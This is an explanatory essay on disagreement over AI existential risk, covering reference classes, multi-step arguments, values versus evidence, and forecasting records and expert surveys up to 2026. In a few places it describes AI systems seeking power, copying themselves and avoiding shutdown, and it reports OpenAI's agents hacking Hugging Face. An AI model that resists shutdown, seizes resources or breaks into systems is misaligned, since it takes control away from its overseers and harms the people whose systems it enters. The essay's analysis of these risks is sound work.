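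In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that there is no suitable reference class for AI existential risk. They suggest that for car accidents, a different choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%. But in their view, animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are not evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The historical record also has no case of human extinction, since everyone who can consult it belongs to a species that has survived so far. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

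Freitas-Groff accepts that the two sides can trade reference classes indefinitely ("reference-class tennis"), but thinks the exercise still shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This seems right, and it means evidence can bear on part of the dispute. The skeptics expected AI to remain more like a tool, with effects resembling those of the internet. If AI systems increasingly pursue goals of their own, the comparison with a rival species becomes more apt, and Nora should give it more weight.

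### How much a long argument is worth

The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a well-known one, with a probability for each step by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened:

1. Powerful AI agents become feasible to build: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
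3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40%.
4. Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do enormous damage: 65%.
5. This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was over the length of such chains. Modest differences in the probability assigned to each step compound quickly. Someone who assigns about 76% to each of six steps gets an overall probability near 20%, while someone who assigns about 33% to each gets one near 0.12%. The two groups could therefore differ by a factor of more than 160 overall but only 2.3 at each step.

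Skeptics also objected that nobody had tested the steps. Blake, the skeptic from the earlier example, said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has a firm grounding in something like mathematics. One step in many of the arguments is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and prevent people from shutting them down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity. If that is correct, an argument that has persuaded many careful people relies on an inadequately supported step.

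The usual reply is that breaking an event into steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, this method implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets implied 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

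Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they forget to assume that all the earlier stages have happened, or they underestimate how much those successes should change their estimate. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every stage they add lowers the overall probability.

Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman, among others, for using many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each estimate did assume success at the earlier steps, and that the method is probably good in general. But a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's post shows how hard the method is to apply. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they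 did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular, and that would also improve the odds of many later steps.

Carlsmith was aware of these problems and treated estimates based on the six steps as lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without all six being true. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone can make an event look almost certain by listing many separate routes to it and slightly overestimating the probability of each.

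Teshi, a concerned participant, thought the two groups were multiplying probabilities from opposite starting points. Skeptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, which Teshi called "default-success" reasoning, while the concerned list what must go right for humanity to survive, or "default-failure". Someone who gives every condition a 50% chance would put extinction at 1.6% if it requires six things to go wrong, but at 98.4% if survival requires six things to go right. The multiplication is correct in both cases, so the dispute is over which outcome requires many conditions.

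Distrust of long arguments is partly a claim about their track record, though it can look like a matter of temperament. When the organisers asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Stella, a concerned participant, wrote that arguments with many steps, vague concepts and no direct evidence "are often wrong". Researchers could measure how often they are wrong, and Rosenberg and colleagues would like to know whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse than others.

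*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should directly test whether AI would cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't, and that even indirect tests typically require building powerful AI. It concludes that theoretical work is crucial. The skeptics said they would revise their views if real systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, which is a reasonable standard if the demonstration comes early enough to act on. How long to wait for one depends partly on how bad it would be to wait too long, and people's values affect how they judge that.

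### Similar dangers, centuries apart

The skeptics took AI catastrophe seriously over long timescales. They put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, similar to the concerned group's 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Both groups also expected that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned.

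| When AI causes severe harm | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Much of this agreement comes from the broad definition of harm rather than the long period. For the period before 2100, the groups' estimates differ by a factor of less than five for severe harm and more than 160 for existential catastrophe. The skeptics gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. But they gave a 0.02% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by then, compared with the concerned group's 12%. The groups may agree that the next thousand years are dangerous but disagree about which harms are likely.

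The two groups disagreed far more about timing. The organisers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as large an advantage over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said never.

Skeptics expected such a long delay after the arrival of powerful AI because some important tasks might still need people, machines might be slow to gain physical skills, and society might choose not to use the technology or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Some of the 405-year difference may come from the question's wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the question covered people who defer to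 AI advisers that serve their interests, or who gradually turn into AI themselves. Some skeptics did expect humans and AI to merge.

These answers count against a simple version of the values explanation, in which skeptics care less about catastrophe or can't bear to imagine it. They also show how people with the same values could want different policies. A pause in AI development today would make much more sense to someone who expects AI to take over in 2045 than to someone who expects it in 2450.

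Values could still affect the disagreement in two ways. People who would rather not act have a motive to believe the danger is real but distant, so the skeptics' dates don't rule out motivated reasoning. People with the same forecast may also care differently about the distant future. To someone who discounts future harm by 1% a year, a disaster in 2450 matters less than 2% as much as the same disaster in 2045, while to someone who doesn't discount, both matter equally.

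### Are standards of evidence values?

The philosopher William James thought standards of evidence express what people care about. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he observed that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are different rules. A person could follow the first by believing everything, including every falsehood, and the second by believing nothing, so everyone has to balance the two. James was replying to the mathematician William Clifford, who had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought this attitude showed a horror of being duped rather than a rule of rationality. Similarly, a skeptic who distrusts long arguments avoids false alarms but may miss a real one.

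James was writing about whether to believe something, whereas forecasters report probabilities. The rules for scoring forecasts involve a similar trade-off. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, but overestimating rare events barely worsens a score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. The other would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. They conclude that unsure forecasters should report the higher end of their range, which would inflate estimates of AI risk. But averaging the possible figures has much the same effect without any scoring rule. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%.

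Richard Pettigrew extends James's idea to priors in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), arguing that people who are more willing to risk being badly wrong for a chance of being nearly right can rationally start with more extreme credences. If so, two people who want the same future might still have different priors because their attitudes to error differ.

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Thomas Kuhn listed five values of this kind that scientists use to judge theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can share all five and still weigh them differently. Copernicus's system, which put the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, and it conflicted with the physics of the time. But it gave a simpler explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, so astronomers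 could reasonably disagree about it. These epistemic values concern what makes a good theory, and are quite different from caring about future generations or disliking regulation.

Heather Douglas has shown how values of the other sort can enter the same judgments. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and reported different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours risks causing needless regulation, and one who ignores them risks leaving people exposed to a poison. Like Rudner, Douglas thinks the consequences of each error may affect how much evidence a scientist demands. But in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas rejects using values as reasons to believe a claim is true. By this standard, people may demand less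 evidence of AI danger because overlooking it would be terrible, but their wish that it weren't real is no reason to judge it unlikely. A survey that records only the final number can't show whether it reflects legitimate caution or wishful thinking.

Many Bayesians would treat a prior as separate from both evidence and preferences, because a person holds it before weighing the evidence and because wanting something doesn't make it likely. Ben and Nora could dread extinction equally but start by putting its probability at 6.69% and 0.0054% respectively. They might then share every fact, interpret it the same way and still disagree. The simple division between evidence-driven and value-driven disagreement would wrongly label the rest a difference in values.

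However, priors can themselves come partly from evidence or values. If Ben's prior summarises what he knows about extinct mammals, he could explain it to Nora and she might adopt it, but she has no reason to if it comes from a gloomy temperament. Probabilities are also unusually hard to separate from preferences when the outcome is extinction. Economists often infer a person's probabilities from the bets they would accept. But someone who won't pay for a bet that wins if humanity dies out may think extinction is impossible, or may just see no use for the winnings.

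### Who has to prove what

Arguments over the burden of proof can be about probabilities or values. The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is about probabilities, because under Bayes' rule a claim with a low prior needs strong evidence to become likely. The participants started from different reference classes and so saw different claims as extraordinary, which meant the maxim couldn't settle their disagreement.

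Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly owes a justification to everyone the restriction would make worse off, and they don't think a forecaster's guess is good enough. They don't object to companies using the same forecasts in their own decisions. Their standard of evidence therefore depends partly on a political value, their view of when coercion is legitimate, and someone who shares it could put the risk at 10% and still oppose the restriction.

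Others think the people who create a risk should have to show that it is acceptable, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine. When the organisers asked for the concerned side's best arguments, Eve, a skeptic, mentioned the argument that AI's rapid progress and likely impact made a precautionary approach appropriate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the forecasts doesn't settle who is right, because it applies to an estimate of 0.1% as much as to one of 10%. The lack of good estimates is therefore no reason to think development is safe. Their conclusion also depends on valuing the freedom to build AI above protection from its possible dangers when the evidence is this poor. Someone who puts protection first could accept everything they say about forecasting and reach the opposite conclusion about policy.

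### Reporting the strength of the evidence

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), the proposed solution is to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side as well. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which only three sides are visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star has a strength of 1/6, the evidence against has a strength of 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Someone who estimates a probability from the visible sides gets

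(1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3.

Lohn then shows how the same formula could produce the two groups' initial forecasts of AI catastrophe:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned participant | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

On these figures, the two people agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much they don't know. A probability based on so little evidence is also sensitive to small changes. If the concerned participant's evidence against catastrophe fell from 0.0015 to 0.0005, their probability of catastrophe would double to 50%.

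The figures are invented, because nobody asked the participants these questions. Lohn infers from the participants' arguments that the concerned group would have reported stronger evidence for catastrophe and the skeptics stronger evidence against it. So the example shows only that a 250-fold gap could exist between people who agree about the case for danger.

Ignorance also matters when a policymaker combines opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined strength of the evidence for catastrophe is 32%. If they instead represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, a standard rule for combining the experts' views gives about 4%.

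Lohn admits that different combination rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts would still be putting numbers on something nobody can measure. Even so, the extra questions could reveal disagreements that a single probability doesn't show. If two experts gave the same three figures and agreed about what a pause would achieve, but only one wanted the pause, they would disagree about how people should act when the size of a danger is unknown.

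## Forecasts after 2022: did new evidence close the gap?

AI systems improved faster between 2023 and 2026 than most forecasters had expected, and both sides could see this. If superforecasters had thought catastrophe was unlikely because they expected slow progress, they should have raised their estimates. But they could accept all the new results without changing their estimates if they had another reason, such as a belief that people can contain dangerous AI.

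### Who saw the progress coming

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. Four concerned AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and the systems did better on all four than most participants had thought likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the results:

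| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each result was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. By Bayes' rule, anyone undecided about which group understood AI progress better should have moved towards the experts, though it is harder to say how far. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65, but that assumes the results were independent, and one improvement in language models could have produced several of them.

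The experts didn't have this advantage on other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had forecast and a sixtieth of what the experts had. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two crude rules, that nothing will change and that the current trend will continue, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen.

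Participants' forecasting accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so neither optimists nor pessimists have reason to defer to the other side based on these scores. But a single score for AI, bioweapons and carbon capture may hide skill at forecasting one of them, and the more worried group did better on the four AI benchmarks.

Forecasters who started later made the same mistake about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous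 open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to review and had made some of them, but judged those harshly too. One of these was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had already scored 94% by September.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more accurate forecasts. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%, but the median was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. One-year forecasts may have been more accurate because errors about the speed of progress had less time to build up. Todd attributes many of the early misses to doubt about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last.

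The skeptics' general outlook also got some support. According to Todd, most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. This fits the skeptics' argument in 2023 that new technology spreads slowly. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early set of predictions. The technical predictions held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on how governments and companies respond as well as on what AI can do, so a good record of predicting AI capabilities is only a partial reason to trust someone's estimate of the danger.

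### The same question nine months apart

To learn whether people have changed their minds, researchers have to ask them again, because scoring their old forecasts doesn't show this. The Forecasting Research Institute does so in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and is planned to run for three years. Its first 339 experts included highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part, and panellists explain their forecasts in writing.

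*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in its first three surveys, and that where they didn't, experts tended to expect faster progress. Individual experts disagreed with each other much more than the two groups did. A quarter of them put the chance that AI will solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 above 81%, while another quarter put it below 30%. Profession explained little of the disagreement across the surveys, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups.

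The panel first forecast in the summer of 2025 how much AI will have affected society by 2040, and answered the question again in April and May 2026. Panellists divided their probabilities among the levels of a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average expected levels in the two surveys. The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times.

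| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, only the experts had changed their forecasts. This time both groups raised theirs, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The evidence explanation predicts this pattern, because people who expected less from AI had more to be surprised by. The public expected the least but hardly changed its forecasts, perhaps because many people don't follow AI closely enough to have seen the evidence.

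Individual forecasts changed less uniformly than the averages suggest. While 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The institute had published the first results in November 2025, so some superforecasters may have moved because they knew what the experts thought. That would be a reasonable response to evidence, but it would make the two groups' new views less independent.

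On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median superforecaster expects this to happen in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. AGI here means AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did.

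The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report of another panel question. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of it. Critics pointed out that the answer was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. An expert who was certain that progress would be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid should answer 23%, but so might one who saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid. The institute changed the wording in the paper and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

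Critics also objected that the slow description was too ambitious. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panellists who expected less had no lower option. One of the researchers replied that people were choosing the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower. That defence is fair, but it means "slow" covers a very wide range of futures. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe use the same descriptions.

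### From progress to danger

A technology could reach level 10 on Silver's scale by curing every disease or by killing everyone, so people can agree about AI's impact without agreeing about its danger. The panel turned to danger in its ninth survey, in May and June 2026. The institute defined a catastrophe as it had for the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for experts' forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI:

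| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary has no matching figures for superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether the two groups have moved closer on catastrophe. It does give forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

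Superforecasters clearly see risks in AI, but they may still doubt that it could kill a tenth of humanity. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also took severe harm from AI much more seriously than extinction. However, almost 70% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

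In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They still disagreed about whether a disaster would ever become large enough to count as a catastrophe, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. New benchmark results can do little to settle this disagreement, because it is about how people will respond to danger.

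These forecasts don't show that experts have become less worried since the tournament, because the panel's experts are different people. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts finished with a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and its superforecasters with 2.13%. The panel's experts were at 5%. The panel recruited hundreds of prominent experts, including many economists and policy specialists, and the lower figure could come entirely from that change in membership. Only repeated answers from the same people, like those on AI's impact, can show that anyone changed their mind.

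AI models' forecasts of the risk also vary. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models in September 2026 for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Companies train such models on much of the same public text, so forecasts can evidently differ fivefold even when they draw on much of the same information.

The panel's tenth survey, in June and July 2026, covered AI's benefits and didn't repeat the catastrophe question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Experts also forecast that rapid progress would mean about 1.15 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, but hardly any change in life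 satisfaction.

Across the two surveys, experts forecast that a world of rapid AI progress would have five times the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 but also ten more years of life expectancy. Two people could accept both forecasts and still disagree about whether to slow AI down, because they give different weight to a longer life and a small chance of disaster. That would be a value-driven disagreement of the threshold kind, and agreeing about AI progress would not remove it.

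### What became of the 2023 cruxes

The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration predicted how various events by 2030 would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe. Some of those events have now happened or come close. The table gives each group's median forecasts from 2023, as Rosenberg and colleagues reported them, and the status of each event in late 2026. Each question had detailed terms, so an event may have happened in substance without strictly meeting them.

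| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, skeptics | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% | Has happened in substance |
| AI becomes highly skilled at forecasting | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% | Close, or has happened |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | No large effect of AI on growth so far |
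| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% | Two of the five show no sign of it |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% | Open |

Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026. This didn't count against the skeptics' forecasts, since they had considered such success twice as likely as the concerned group had. It was also a poor crux. If AI did solve new problems, the median skeptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned forecast would be 20%, slightly lower than the forecast of about 24% if it didn't.

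AI forecasting has advanced almost as clearly. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the best systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a separate contest by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. The margin had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If this progress counts as a yes, the median skeptic's forecast should double to 0.20%, and the median concerned forecast should be 26%, compared with the 21% expected if it hadn't happened.

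If the participants kept to these figures, the two groups' estimates would still differ by a factor of more than 100 after either event. They had said beforehand that this sort of progress would hardly affect their disagreement, so the fact that they still disagree after several years of rapid progress isn't a sign that anyone ignored the evidence. Several advances together, though, might have changed their estimates more than one alone.

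The questions that mattered more are mostly still open. The best shared crux was whether an evaluator would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 raised related fears, but the incident isn't an evaluator's finding that a model can do all three.

The question about alignment researchers looks likely to resolve as no. Two of the five researchers, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, were still warning of the danger in 2026. If neither halves his estimate, the other three would all have to halve theirs for the question to resolve as yes. A no would put the concerned group's median forecast at about 32%, which would widen the gap between the groups.

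Deaths caused by AI could move the skeptics more. They said in 2023 that they would raise their forecast to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events, but gave this only a 0.25% chance by 2030. In the panel's ninth survey, superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such a disaster would come by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 17% chance of such a disaster by 2031. It could count as the first of the two events in the 2023 question if enough people died, but wouldn't meet the question's terms by itself.

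Nobody seems to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants since 2023, so we can't tell whether they have updated as they said they would. Asking them again would be an easy way to test for motivated reasoning. A skeptic who said they would double their risk estimate if AI became skilled at forecasting, but who now finds reasons not to, may be protecting a conclusion. Doubling the estimate as promised, from 0.10% to 0.20%, would still leave the skeptic almost as far from the concerned group as before.

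## Surveys of researchers and officials: do risk estimates and policy preferences come apart?

People might still disagree about whether to slow AI down even if they agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe. If optimists and pessimists differ only in their evidence, people who give the same probability should want similar policies, but they should want different ones if they differ in how likely a catastrophe must be before they would act. Surveys of AI researchers, safety leaders and US national security officials offer several tests of this.

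### The test in numbers

Two people with exactly the same values could hold different forecasts, such as the final 20% and 0.12% from the adversarial collaboration. For each person, an action is worth taking when their credence is higher than C/L, the cost of the action divided by the loss it would prevent.

| C/L | Person at 20% | Person at 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Act | Act |
| 0.05 | Act | Don't act |
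| 0.3 | Don't act | Don't act |

These two people would agree about very cheap measures and very expensive ones. They would disagree about any measure with a ratio between 0.0012 and 0.2, even though they care about the same things equally. A policy dispute between optimists and pessimists is therefore not evidence by itself that their values differ, and agreement on a cheap policy is not evidence that their forecasts are close.

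Differences in values could also offset the gap in probability estimates. If the person at 0.12% judged the loss, relative to the cost, to be about 167 times as large as the person at 20% did, the two would favor the same actions. If the factor were 300, only the person at 0.12% would favor some actions. For example, an action with a cost-to-loss ratio of 0.3 for the person at 20%, too high to justify acting, would have a ratio of 0.001 for the other, which is low enough.

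Researchers need each person's risk estimate and policy preference so that they can compare the preferences of people who give the same estimate. Suppose a group's median estimate is 5% and half the group wants a pause. The supporters might all be at 30% and the opponents at 0.1%, as the evidence explanation predicts, or everyone might be at 5% but have different thresholds for supporting a pause.

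### Skeptics who thought their own numbers were high

The adversarial collaboration didn't survey its participants about policy, but some of them raised the subject. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, many skeptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. One called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another put scare quotes around "risk-concerned", the name for the other side, because they felt concerned too.

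The skeptic wanted the same policy response to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, which the threshold rule does not always support. Under that rule, a measure that cost 10% of the loss would be worth taking at 25% but not at 1%. The skeptic may have had only low-cost measures in mind, such as safety testing. Or they may have treated "too high" as a fixed limit, like a legal limit on a pollutant, in which case a government would have to act on both risks as long as both exceeded the limit.

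How much the two groups agree about policy may depend on which disaster they are asked about. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would reach a limit of 1%, but only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe, which would fall below it.

### AI researchers in 2023

The largest set of estimates from AI researchers comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares, who adapted this question for their Harvard audience, report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

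AI Impacts asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human *inability to control* advanced AI. The median was 10%. Taken together, the answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, again had a median of 5%.

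An effect of this size complicates the test. If changing a few words can double an estimate, a person with a threshold of 7% could give an estimate above or below it depending on the wording. Their policy preference could then seem inconsistent with their estimate even if they followed the threshold rule perfectly.

Critics also objected to the survey's framing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich complains that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told people to assume that AI will eventually outperform humans at every task. He thinks almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, another researcher, took part in the survey and later regretted it.

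About 70% of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but they were split on the pace of AI progress. When asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% chose the current pace, and the rest chose faster progress. Three times as many chose "much faster" (15.6%) as "much slower", according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*.

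These totals put a limit on how closely preferences could have followed estimates. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 5% chose "much slower". Even if every one of that 5% was among the worried, about a third of all researchers must have put the risk at 10% or more without wanting progress to be much slower. (This is approximate, because different subsets of researchers answered different questions.)

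These researchers' policy preferences don't simply follow from their risk estimates, but the results don't show why. Some may support a slowdown only at a high level of risk because they value what AI could do for medicine or poverty. Others may think slower progress wouldn't make AI any safer. The near-consensus on safety research fits either explanation, since research requires little sacrifice compared with a slowdown, and almost everyone would support it even at a low level of risk.

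What researchers worry about most doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The title of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that existential threats did not dominate the answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening or because they give more weight to harms they can see. The two surveys therefore don't contradict each other. The UCL question may come closer to measuring what researchers care about, but the answers also depend on how likely they think each harm is, so it can't isolate values either.

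Opinion on the pace of progress may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The question was different, so this result does not show a rise from the earlier 35%. The majority could reflect higher estimates of the risk, a lower threshold for acting on it, or more confidence that a slowdown would work.

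### Safety leaders who wanted the money spent elsewhere

Leaders of the AI safety field were the most worried respondents in any of these surveys. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting organised by the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered a survey about risks and priorities, and 59 let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The attendees were a selected group, and critics of the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook.

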